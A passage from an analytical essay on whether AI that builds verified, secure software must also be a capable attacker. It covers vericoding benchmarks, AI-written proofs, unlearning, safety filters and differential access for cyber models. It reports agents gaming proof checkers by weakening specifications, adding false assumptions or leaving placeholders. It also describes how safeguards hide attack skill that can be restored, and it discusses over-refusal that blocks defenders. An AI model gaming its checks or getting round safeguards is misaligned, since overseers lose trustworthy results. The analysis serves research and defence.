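The small models were prone to false alarms. After a reader raised the point, Fort gave six of them the FreeBSD function with the flaw repaired, three times each, and they reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. A repaired function looks much like a flawed one, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower, but the result shows that a model can correctly flag flawed code without being able to recognise sound code. Only one of the six, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time on both versions.

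An AI can remove many false alarms by trying to trigger each suspected flaw. If the program crashes, the flaw is real. Anthropic's own search worked partly this way, according to Fort. Because this method involves triggering flaws, an AI that searches large codebases well can probably carry out at least the first steps of an attack. A system that finds flaws everywhere is equally useful to an attacker whether its skill comes from the model or from the software around it, so Fort's argument that a good system can make up for a weak model does little to resolve the dilemma, even if it is correct.

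Later tests covered more than a single function. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's published tool over about 50 FreeBSD files with two freely available models. Both seemed to have missed the flaw at first, but a second run led clearbluejar to qualify that result. Fifty files are a fairer test than one function, though somebody still had to choose the right part of the operating system.

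The small models did less well at planning an attack. The exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting the instructions across 15 messages. None of the smaller models proposed that, even when Fort described the problem to them. Several proposed other methods, which he did not run. Fort agrees that this kind of invention sets Mythos Preview apart, and adds that most defensive work requires it less often than reliable finding and patching.

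### Rewards in training

One argument for expecting attack to stay ahead of defence is that attack is easier to teach. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. To train an attacker, a developer can hide a flag and reward the model whenever it retrieves the flag. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call success in attack "self-certifying", because a working exploit needs no further proof. But to reward a model for missing no attacks, a developer would already have to know every possible attack.

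EVMbench provides some support. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, the exploitation score rose from 31.9% with GPT-5 to 72.2% with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI attributed the strong result to the task's explicit goal. In the detection task, however, agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw. This shows that a clear goal helps a model during a test. It is weaker evidence about training, because none of these benchmarks compared models trained on different kinds of reward.

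Patching is a good test of the argument because it is defensive work with a clear reward. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues score a patch as *S* × *F*, where *S* is 1 if the known exploits fail and *F* is 1 if the program's tests still pass. A computer can calculate this score without human help. If clear rewards are what matters, models should have quickly learned to patch known flaws. They did, as the best agents in BountyBench were already patching 90% of its flaws in 2025, well before any model could exploit many of the flaws in ExploitGym.

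Even a clear reward also teaches a model little if the model rarely earns it. A model that produces a working exploit once in a thousand attempts is rewarded only once, while a model that patches half the flaws it is given learns from nearly every attempt. This may be why exploitation improved later than patching, and then improved fast once models succeeded often enough to learn from it. Developers can speed up this learning by rewarding intermediate steps, such as reading memory that should be out of reach.

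The argument that attack is easier to learn than defence therefore applies only to the part of defence that has no automatic score, which is making sure that no flaws remain. A patching reward covers only the exploits that the developer already has, so a model can earn it in full and leave other flaws in place. A proof checker avoids this problem, because an accepted proof rules out every attack that the specification covers. With the right specification, it could give secure construction a reward as clear as a captured flag.

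## Tests of whether AI can write software with proofs

Rewarding a model for proofs that a checker accepts works only if the model can sometimes write such proofs for useful programs. The bounds check in the appointment program needed a three-step proof, while the proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Tests since 2025 show where AI's ability falls between these two, and which kinds of model write proofs best. The kind of model matters for the dilemma because a model trained on proofs and little else might be able to build secure software without being able to attack any.

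### From specification to accepted proof

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define *vericoding* as having an AI model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes code that may contain bugs. In vericoding, a proof checker accepts the model's work or returns error messages, and the model can then revise the program or the proof. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks.

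A short example comes from Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a benchmark in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. It concerns a bank's ledger. Slightly simplified, one of the specifications is:

```
for every id and every ledger:
    if   accountExists id ledger = false
    then getBalance id (createAccount id ledger) = 0
```

In words, a customer who had no account and opens one has a balance of zero. Suppose the model stores the ledger as a list of customers and balances, puts each new account at the front, and looks up a balance by reading from the front until it finds the customer. The proof is then very short, because the lookup reads the new entry first, and that entry's balance is zero.

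If the model adds new accounts at the end instead, the program is still correct, but harder to prove correct. The proof has to show, for ledgers of any length, that the lookup passes every earlier entry without stopping, which is true because the customer had no account before. A model that writes its own program can choose the version that is easier to prove.

### Specifications that ask too little

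A program that erased everyone else's account whenever it opened a new one would also satisfy the ledger specification. So would a program that reported every balance as zero. Ye and colleagues reduce the risk of accepting such programs by writing several specifications that constrain the same functions. A rule that opening an account leaves all other balances unchanged would exclude the first program, and a rule about deposits would exclude the second.

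In the extreme case, a model that can edit the specification can replace the requirement with "true", which every program satisfies. It can also add a false assumption, from which anything can be proved, or leave a gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. Bursuc and colleagues barred models from changing the specifications and searched the models' solutions for such tricks before running the checker.

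Ye and colleagues go further, with a grader that takes only the parts the agent was supposed to write, inserts them into a fresh copy of the task, and rejects any proof that relies on an assumption outside an approved list. A set of rules and a language model then check for subtler tricks. These precautions matter with strong models. The grader rejected the best agent's work for cheating on 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to prove.

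People's mistakes are harder to guard against. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so the models had correctly solved the wrong problems. In Vero, agents can also submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference program is wrong. These proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They can reveal contradictions but not missing requirements.

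Some benchmarks also require the model to write the specification. In *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the model's specification has to match one that it never sees. *VERINA* (2025) scores the code, specification and proof separately. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), the model writes a specification from a description of what users need and has to rely on it from then on. The benchmark counts a task as solved only if the specification covers the requirements and the code is valid.

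All these checks depend on a benchmark designer who already knows what the program should do. The clinic has no hidden answer to compare with, so somebody would still have to check any specification an untrusted AI wrote for its own login program.

### Benchmark scores

Early results were modest. In May 2025, Thakur and colleagues reported that every method they tried struggled to complete the whole task in CLEVER, a set of 161 problems in Lean. Four months later, Bursuc and colleagues released 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine general models on most of the usable ones.

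| Language | Specifications tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

People usually quote the percentages in the last column, as Tegmark did in his talk. These percentages combine the successes of all nine models, so they overstate what any one model could do.

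Success rates depend heavily on the language. At least one model solved 87% of the tasks taken from VERINA when they were in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass many of the proof's steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to find a sequence of commands that completes the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026) therefore describes the main barrier as syntax in Dafny and Verus, and search in Lean.

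Models have improved quickly at the easier job of proving that an existing program is correct. On one set of 782 Dafny tasks, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 about a year later. Progress at writing verified code is harder to measure, because researchers have moved on to more difficult tests. *VeriContest* (2026) introduced 1,006 problems from programming competitions and found that ten models were much worse at writing verified code than ordinary code.

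The problems in these benchmarks are small. Bursuc and colleagues say that a solution usually takes fewer than 100 lines. The median program in CyberGym-E2E, where agents had to find and repair flaws, has about 613,000 lines, and browsers and the Linux kernel have tens of millions.

### Larger programs

Vero tests AI on programs with several interdependent parts. Its 43 tasks come from real projects, including smart contracts, distributed systems and widely used Python libraries, and contain 2,705 specifications in total. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, fully solved 27 of the 43 tasks within the 90-minute limit. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight, although it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

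GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 tasks. An unproved specification may mean that the program violates it, and an attacker needs only one violation. Few of the 16 unfinished tasks were missing just one or two proofs, and nine had more than ten specifications left. Most of these depended on *invariants*, facts that stay true throughout a program's run, which the agent had to discover before it could prove anything else.

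In five cases across three tasks, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one, and proved all 250 specifications. The same agents proved only 201 when working with the original algorithms. The freedom to change the code is an advantage that secure construction has in theory, and the agents used it without any help. It didn't always help them, because in other tasks their changes broke proofs elsewhere.

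Even these tasks are much smaller than they sound. GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of code for each, along with about 1,077 lines of proof, while the original projects averaged about 2,900 lines. People had also already divided each task into functions and written the specifications.

Better procedures can make up for some of the models' weaknesses. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) asked AI to write distributed key-value stores, programs that keep the same data on several computers. Ordinary coding agents with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 met only two of seven specifications. A system that developed the code and proof together, and learned from its failed attempts, met all seven. Each took about 6.8 hours and cost about $106 on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the system was 200 times faster than experts.

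The largest program that AI has both written and proved correct may be lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. De Moura, who created the Lean language, says in his talk *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs translated zlib from C into Lean, passed the library's tests, and proved the code correct for every possible input. He says people had not expected this to be possible yet.

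A Claude agent later ran lean-zip about 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no flaws in the proved code, but it found a way to disable the archive reader, which had no proof. It also found a buffer overflow in the software that every Lean program needs to run. The flaws found earlier in CompCert and the distributed systems were also outside what had been proved.

### Code without proofs

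Most AI-written code comes without any proof. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that such software is "generally filled with vulnerabilities" because models write insecure code and the people who ask for it don't understand security. He gives no rate, so his judgement can't be compared with the benchmark scores. He says the problem may persist because models learn from huge amounts of badly written code.

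Schneier expects models to improve, partly because AI tools that find vulnerabilities can help train other models to avoid them. This would be an awkward solution to the dilemma, since developers would need a model that is good at finding flaws to produce one that is good at building secure software. Feedback from a proof checker avoids this problem and is stricter. Schneier thinks code with no vulnerabilities is impossible and hopes instead for code whose vulnerabilities are hard to find. Such code offers less protection as attackers improve.

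### Proofs about existing software

AI has recently proved theorems about much larger programs than the ones it writes with proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, about three-quarters as many as seL4's C code. The work took 102 days, including developing a new proof method. xv6 was not designed to be easy to verify, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich left it unchanged apart from bug fixes and a few minor changes.

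The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. It is longer partly because it covers the machine instructions and describes the processor in far more detail, including page tables, interrupts and sudden loss of power. People would find such a proof extremely tedious to write, but its length is hardly a problem for an AI or a proof checker.

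The theorem is narrower than the claim that xv6 is secure. One part of it is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the machine can display only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. A machine that displayed nothing would also satisfy this, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it responds. The theorem doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets, whereas a later proof about seL4 rules this out except through timing channels. A complete AI-assisted proof about a kernel can therefore still leave out something that a clinic would need.

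A bigger project followed in November, on the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code verified the protocol's core protections down to machine instructions. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that this took four weeks and quotes Kohli and Chaudhuri's claim that nobody had verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before, with or without AI.

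Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of proof on the protocol's reasoning and 5.3 million on whether the instructions follow it. Kohli and Chaudhuri write only "over three million lines" in their own summary.

A computer checks all those lines, but people have to trust the specifications and descriptions of the machine that the proof is about. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that these run to some 26,000 lines, and a mistake in them could make the theorem misleading. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did find an error in the standard formal description of the processor they used. The Signal proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic components work. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it covers a test program for one-to-one messaging,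 not all of Signal's library.

To check that their specifications were not too weak, the DeepMind researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that the system proved both versions insecure, whereas they would have passed an empty specification.

This is reassuring about the specifications, but a proof that a program is insecure may help an attacker as much as a model checker's counterexample does. The researchers already knew about these two bugs, so the test doesn't measure how well the system finds new ones. The xv6 work is better evidence of that because it found 11 bugs in the kernel, including some that would crash it.

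Complexity theory suggests a distinction between building new programs and judging existing ones, and both projects support it. The work that protects Signal's users could put users at risk if it were applied to a program with weaker code.

### General models and specialised provers

Most of the models that prove software correct today are general models, and some of them are also strong attackers. GPT-5.5 had the best score on Vero and exploited the second-most flaws of the models tested on ExploitGym, after Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove a famous theorem about whole numbers, and Claude models are also among the best at finding flaws. This doesn't show that proving requires an ability to attack, because general models get better at many things at once and their developers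 train them for many kinds of work.

A *specialised prover* might be able to build secure software without being able to attack it. It would learn mathematics and verified programming, but not how browsers arrange their memory or how intruders move through a network. Companies have reasons to build such a prover. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz names the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence among those that hope to verify the world's software with Lean.

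The evidence on whether such provers are good enough is mixed. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, reports that Goedel-Code-Prover completed 54.0% of the benchmark's correctness proofs when given working programs, while the best general reasoning model completed 23.6%. On two other sets of results, however, the audit found that agents based on Claude Code did best. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built for mathematical proofs, came close behind, while specialised models that write a whole proof at once did much worse.

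*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also reports results that favour general models. Its method gives a whole theorem to a general coding agent, lets it choose its own approach, and accepts only complete proofs that pass the checker. The agent proved all 318 theorems in a library about formal languages, while earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. The comparison isn't entirely fair to specialised training, because the agent could also respond to detailed feedback. A specialised prover with the same tools might do much better than the older systems.

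Knowledge of pure mathematics is probably not enough to write software with proofs. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did poorly on their Lean tasks because most training in Lean covers mathematical theorems rather than programs. Metz reports that software is much messier than mathematics. A prover for real systems would therefore need training on verified code, which would teach it something about how programs work and fail.

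A specialised prover might not need to know everything that a general model knows, because people can supply some of that knowledge formally. The xv6 agents could consult a formal description of the processor to see how it handles interrupts, instead of relying on their training. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. At DeepMind, human experts reviewed every specification. In a similar arrangement, people who understand software could decide what to prove and how to divide up the work, while a specialised prover wrote the millions of tedious lines.

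This arrangement is the most promising way to have a builder that is a poor attacker, but neither project tested it. Both relied on general models for the proofs, and those models' wider knowledge may have contributed more than people realized. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) suggests a further reason for caution, which is that AI can prove more of a program when it has a closely related proof to follow. Many real systems have no such proof.

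A specialised prover would probably be bad at much of what intruders do, such as stealing passwords, choosing targets and avoiding alarms, but it could still help an attacker who was good at them. If it could verify Signal using a formal description of a processor, it could use the same description to examine other programs for that processor, and the attacker could ask it to prove them insecure. He would have to write specifications and pay for a great deal of computing, so he might prefer a general model that can read the code and try things. A specialised prover would help defenders more than attackers as long as attackers had other tools that were cheaper to use.

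The prover benchmarks described here contain no attack tasks, so a high score on them is no evidence that a prover is harmless. A direct test would give a specialised prover the tasks from CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym and compare its results with those of a general model that proves equally well. Researchers would have to translate the tasks into a form the prover can process. Otherwise, it might fail only because it had never learned to use a command line, and anyone could get around that by connecting it to a model that can use one.

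## Attempts to keep defensive skill and remove attacking skill

A specialised prover would be a poor attacker because it has never learned to attack. General models are a harder case because they pick up attacking skill while learning to program. Their developers can try to remove the skill, or they can leave it and restrict its use. Only removal would refute the dilemma, because a model that can attack but normally refuses is still a dangerous attacker.

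### What would count as removal

To show that a model has lost its attacking skill, testers would have to switch off every safeguard, push the model to keep trying, and still find that it attacks badly, since refusals and early stopping also produce low attack scores. Its scores for repairing flaws and writing secure programs would have to stay high. The attacking skill would also have to be hard to restore, or anyone who stole the model could train it back in. Enough training can teach almost any model to attack, so removal is a matter of degree. It works if restoring the skill takes an attacker more resources than getting it somewhere else.

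Suppose a developer removes the attack string `' OR '1'='1` and every description of similar attacks from a model. The model would still contain the fact that a quotation mark ends a piece of text in a database query, because it couldn't write queries without it, and it could work out the attack again from that fact. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove knowledge that every database programmer needs.

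A model made to forget how to attack would keep some defensive skill. It could write safe login forms by following the rule that typed text always goes to the database separately from the query, and it could flag old forms that break the rule. But it would struggle with flaws that no rule covers, which are common in legacy software.

### Unlearning and filtered data

*Unlearning* is further training that makes a model lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. A well-known early test of it is WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, chosen because the knowledge behind them could help someone cause serious harm. The WMDP paper also introduced an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The method lowered scores on the hazardous questions almost to the level of guessing, with little loss of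 general knowledge.

Computer security was a partial exception, because scores on ordinary questions about the subject also dropped, and defenders need those answers as much as attackers do. Later researchers found that modest further training often restored the lost knowledge, which suggests that unlearning had hidden much of it without erasing it.

Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of hacking because an agent with tools can look up facts it has forgotten. It can also run a program, watch it crash and reason from the result, as GPT-5.4 did when it started with a five-line input and gained control of a browser component.

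Developers can also filter their training data so that a model never reads about exploits. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, doubt that this works. They argue that many attacks come from reasoning about how a system behaves, which a model that reasons well about code can do without having memorised any exploit. They are similarly sceptical of editing a model's internal representations to suppress a behaviour, because such edits often fail in situations the editors did not anticipate. They rely on earlier studies and reasoning, and do not measure how much attacking skill a filtered model would lose, but their argument implies that a filter strict enough to work would probably also remove much of the model's programming ability.

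### Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026 Anthropic reported trying something like removal on a leading commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. It said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it did not explain the method. Anthropic also described Opus 4.7 as notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, so the model looks like a direct test of whether cyber capabilities can be separated from software engineering skill.

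The Decoder reported that Anthropic was deliberately throttling Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, but the model's CyberGym score was barely lower than its predecessor's. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Opus 4.7 reproduced 73% of the known flaws in CyberGym, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview reproduced 83%.

Another test uses the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic gives the model crashes in 50 categories and asks it to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. The model makes five attempts per category, 250 in all. Opus 4.6 produced a complete exploit in 0.8% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%, while Mythos Preview did so in 72%. According to thezvi, partial successes, in which the model gains some control over the processor, rose from 22.8% with Opus 4.6 to 45.2% with Opus 4.7. A later Anthropic document gives 35.2%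 for Opus 4.7, which is still an increase.

These scores fit several explanations. The effort may have held back a skill that would otherwise have grown with the model's programming ability, or it may have done very little. It may also have made the model less persistent but no less able, which would fit its behaviour on ExploitGym, where it exploited fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 and often stopped early. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 cannot show which explanation is right, because much else changed between them. A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model in the same way, apply the reduction to only one, and test both on attack and defence with the safeguards off.

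### Leaving out the cyber training

A developer can also decline to train a model for cyber tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic chose not to train Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on such tasks, and that Opus 5's cyber scores rose anyway. Anthropic thinks the smaller Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill also "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 allows a closer comparison. It covers the Firefox test and an internal test based on OSS-Fuzz, with about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. Each starting point is a place where a program accepts input. With no hint about what might be wrong, the model has to find a flaw, trigger a crash and get as close as it can to controlling the program. The table combines these results with those from the Opus 4.8 system card, all with safeguards off.

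| Model | Firefox: at least partial success | Firefox: complete exploit | OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | OSS-Fuzz: full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 38.5% | 0 targets |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 targets |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 targets |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 80% | 13 targets |

Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but turns far fewer of them into exploits. Under the fifth premise, this kind of gap should not exist, yet it appears in a model that is extremely good at finding flaws. Even Mythos 5 took full control of fewer than 2% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, so the difference there is less impressive than it looks, but the Firefox results show a gap in the same direction.

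The gap may have little to do with the missing cyber training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and thezvi attributes part of the Mythos line's lead to its greater size. The gap also doesn't look stable. The share of attempts that produced a complete Firefox exploit rose from about one in eleven with Opus 4.8 to more than half with Opus 5. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the V8 engine, Opus 4.8 produced two exploits that ran arbitrary code, while Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132. If Anthropic is right that general improvement accounts for Opus 5's skill, then leaving out cyber training delayed skill at exploitation by roughly one generation of models.

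Opus 5 has also caught up with the Mythos models in attacks on simulated company networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an early version of Opus 5 on *cyber ranges*, closed networks built for practice attacks. The model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in eight of ten attempts. On a harder range with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, though it was less consistent than the Mythos models. The institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had a foothold inside. Nobody was defending the test networks, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded ones. Many of the steps exploit outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which hardly requires the skill that Opus 5 lacks.

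Withholding cyber training did not stop Opus 5 from becoming good at finding flaws, so a model like it would also be useful to a human attacker who could write exploits but had trouble finding flaws.

### The same ability with different safeguards

The main method in use is restriction. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, as are their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Mythos 5 was the strongest model Anthropic had evaluated on cyber tasks, and Fable 5 is the version for general use. The Hacker News (2026) explains that separate AI systems monitor Fable 5's conversations for misuse. When one of them flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch.

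OpenAI has made similar arrangements. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, while OpenAI plans wider access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Its earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber had only a limited release.

Opus 5 has a two-stage filter. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of prohibited exchanges, with extra weight on long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. The detector works with the model's internal representations, as does the editing that Zhuo and colleagues discuss, but it only reads them.

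Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 show how much attacking skill such a filter can hide. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the flaws without safeguards and 7.1% with them, while Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% and 1.0%. In the Firefox test, neither model earned any points with its safeguards on. The filtered CyberGym scores make Opus 4.8 look like the weaker attacker, even though it was the stronger one.

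The model did not change between these runs. Developers can also restore access to the ability without retraining. Anthropic exempts approved security professionals from some of the blocks through its Cyber Verification Program, and it keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, for testing. The exemption would be useless if the model no longer had the attacking skill.

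Safeguards can fail, and they don't change the intentions of an AI that might act on its own. But a filter that makes misuse rare is still valuable to a hospital that criminals would otherwise attack, even if it doesn't fully resolve the dilemma.

### Where developers draw the line

To restrict attack but allow defence, a developer has to sort tasks into one or the other. Anthropic's policies show how hard this is. They treat some work, such as writing computer worms, as almost always harmful. They class exploit development as risky work with some good uses, and flaw finding as work with many good uses and some potential for harm. The default treatment differs between models:

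| Task | How a defender uses it | How an attacker uses it | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a known flaw | Closes it | Learns from the patch where the flaw was | Allowed | Allowed, with false alarms | Allowed, with fewer false alarms |
| Finding flaws in source code | Repairs them | Looks for a way in | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | Checks purchased software | Looks for a way in | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
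| Writing exploits | Proves that a flaw is serious | Breaks in | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Writing worms | Almost never | Spreads an attack automatically | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the last row is almost purely offensive. The others describe work that both defenders and attackers do, so developers have to guess who is asking. For example, Anthropic expects people who search compiled programs to be attackers more often than people who search source code, because companies usually have the source code of their own products and attackers often have only the compiled version.

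This rule works less well for open-source software, because anyone can read the code. An attacker can present Linux or FreeBSD code as their own project. In *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the Opus 5 system card, thezvi observes that the rule favours those who publish only compiled programs. It may still prevent more harm than it causes, because it also lets open-source maintainers search their own code. But finding a flaw takes the same skill whoever owns the program, so the rule does not separate defensive skill from attacking skill, even though it treats customers differently.

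### Differential access

*Differential access* takes this sorting of customers further. Its advocates want developers to supply strong cyber models to defenders as well as keep them away from criminals. Developers would choose the defenders by how securely they can handle the AI and how much other people depend on them.

The more dangerous a model is, the less widely its developer would share it. Models with modest skills could go to everyone, with early access or subsidies for companies that protect power grids and hospitals. For riskier models, the developer would check customers' identities and monitor what they do. Only a handful of organisations would get the most dangerous ones. In the strictest version, almost nobody would be allowed to use the model directly. Its owner, perhaps a government, would run it against the systems of clients who ask for a test and tell them what it found.

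The clinic would be a poor candidate for access to the strongest models. It holds sensitive records, but it has no security staff to use an exploit-writing AI or stop a thief from misusing it. The company that sells login software to hundreds of clinics is a better candidate because it can protect all of them with one fix, but only if they install it. The plan therefore also has to reach defenders who never use the AI.

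Withholding a model from everyone is also risky, because attackers may steal it, build something similar or use a freely available model that is only slightly weaker, while defenders have nothing comparable. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to avoid this by giving selected organisations, chosen as important defenders, early access to Mythos Preview. How much the head start helps depends on how many flaws they can repair before attackers get similar tools.

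Differential access assumes that the dilemma's sixth step is right. If an AI could secure the world's software without being a dangerous attacker, its developers could give it to everyone and would not need to rank defenders. Differential access responds to the danger by carefully choosing who controls the attacker. This is a reasonable response to human misuse but a poor one if the AI's own intentions are in doubt, because vetting customers does not make the AI itself safe.

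### What restrictions cost defenders

Filters also block people protecting systems, and measurements of how often this happens are still rough. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, used without special instructions, refused 0.36% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But that figure covers 16 policy areas and excludes Anthropic's real-time filters, so it doesn't measure how often those filters block defenders.

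The CyberGym results are more informative because the test involves triggering known flaws, which both attackers and maintainers do. Maintainers do it to check whether a reported bug is real before they fix it. Anthropic's policy for Opus 4.8 allows people to look for flaws, but the model's default safeguards removed nearly all of its success on this task. The filter probably treats an input that causes a crash as the beginning of an exploit, which it often is.

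Anthropic had an AI model pick out the purely defensive conversations from a sample of security-related conversations with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, and they caught nearly as many harmful requests, so a better filter can spare defenders without helping attackers much. However, the sample would not include defenders who had already given up on Claude because of its filters. Such rates can also be unstable. In BountyBench, o3's refusal rate shifted when the harness changed.

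Even an accurate filter can block more defenders than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 security requests come from defenders and 100 from attackers. A filter that blocks 2% of the defenders' requests and 95% of the attackers' will block 198 requests from defenders and 95 from attackers, so about two-thirds of the blocked requests are legitimate. The developer may still prefer this to letting the attackers through, since one successful attack can do far more damage than a delayed repair.

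Such restrictions do the most harm in an emergency. When the AI platform Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it apparently tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, according to thezvi's reading of the reports. He blames Hugging Face for not applying for an exemption beforehand. That criticism may be fair for a firm with a security team, but the clinic would probably not learn about exemptions until its own emergency had begun.

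### The case for teaching AI to hack

Zhuo and colleagues object to the aim of removing attacking skill. They think that defenders need AI that attacks well, and that trying to keep models harmless leaves defenders unprepared for attackers who face no such limits. The best CyberGym result they listed in February 2026 was 28.9%. Mythos Preview soon reached 83%, which supports their sense of urgency.

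The argument is mainly economic. Sophisticated attacks used to take months of expert work, so criminals saved them for valuable targets and used crude automatic tools on everyone else. An AI agent can tailor an attack to each victim for very little money, so even rare successes can be profitable. If an attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand brings in $5,000, a thousand attempts cost $1,000 and bring in five times as much. Under these conditions, small clinics and obscure programs become worth attacking.

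Restrictions on commercial models do not stop an attacker who runs a freely available model on his own computers or trains one himself. Zhuo and colleagues therefore argue that defenders should use attacking agents on their own systems to predict which flaws criminals will exploit, as companies already pay human testers to do. Zhuo and colleagues propose better tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents trained to find flaws in real software rather than agents that follow a fixed procedure. The attacking agents would stay inside closed and audited cyber ranges, and their findings would be used to train "defensive-only agents" for use outside.

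The argument is strong for legacy software, where somebody has to find the flaws before a criminal does. It applies less well to defences built into the systems themselves, which Zhuo and colleagues mostly leave aside. The engineers who isolated the helicopter's camera software did not have to predict how anyone would attack it, and a proof of the clinic's new login program would cover attacks that no agent had tried.

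Keeping the attacking agents in cyber ranges also brings back the problem of davidad's containment vessel, because existing security methods would have to protect agents that criminals and governments want to steal. Zhuo and colleagues could reply that others will build such agents anyway, so refusing to build them only leaves defenders without any. The strength of this reply depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of freely available ones. If the gap is small, one more attacking agent in a guarded laboratory adds little danger.

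The last part of the proposal assumes that an agent can learn from an attacker's discoveries and remain purely defensive, which is impossible according to the dilemma. The agent would train on flaws and their repairs, so it would learn where programs go wrong. It might start out poor at writing exploits, as Opus 5 is compared with Mythos 5. But Opus 5 is already far better at writing them than Opus 4.8 was, even though Anthropic had not trained it to do so.

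## What AI systems did to real software in 2026

Benchmarks test models on flaws that researchers have chosen, and nobody is harmed if a flaw stays open. In 2026 AI models also worked on browsers, cryptographic libraries and company systems that people were using. These cases were not experiments, so they are weaker evidence about where a model's skill comes from. But unlike the benchmarks, they show what happens after a model finds a flaw, when the owner has to repair it before somebody else exploits it.

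### Finding and exploiting in Project Glasswing

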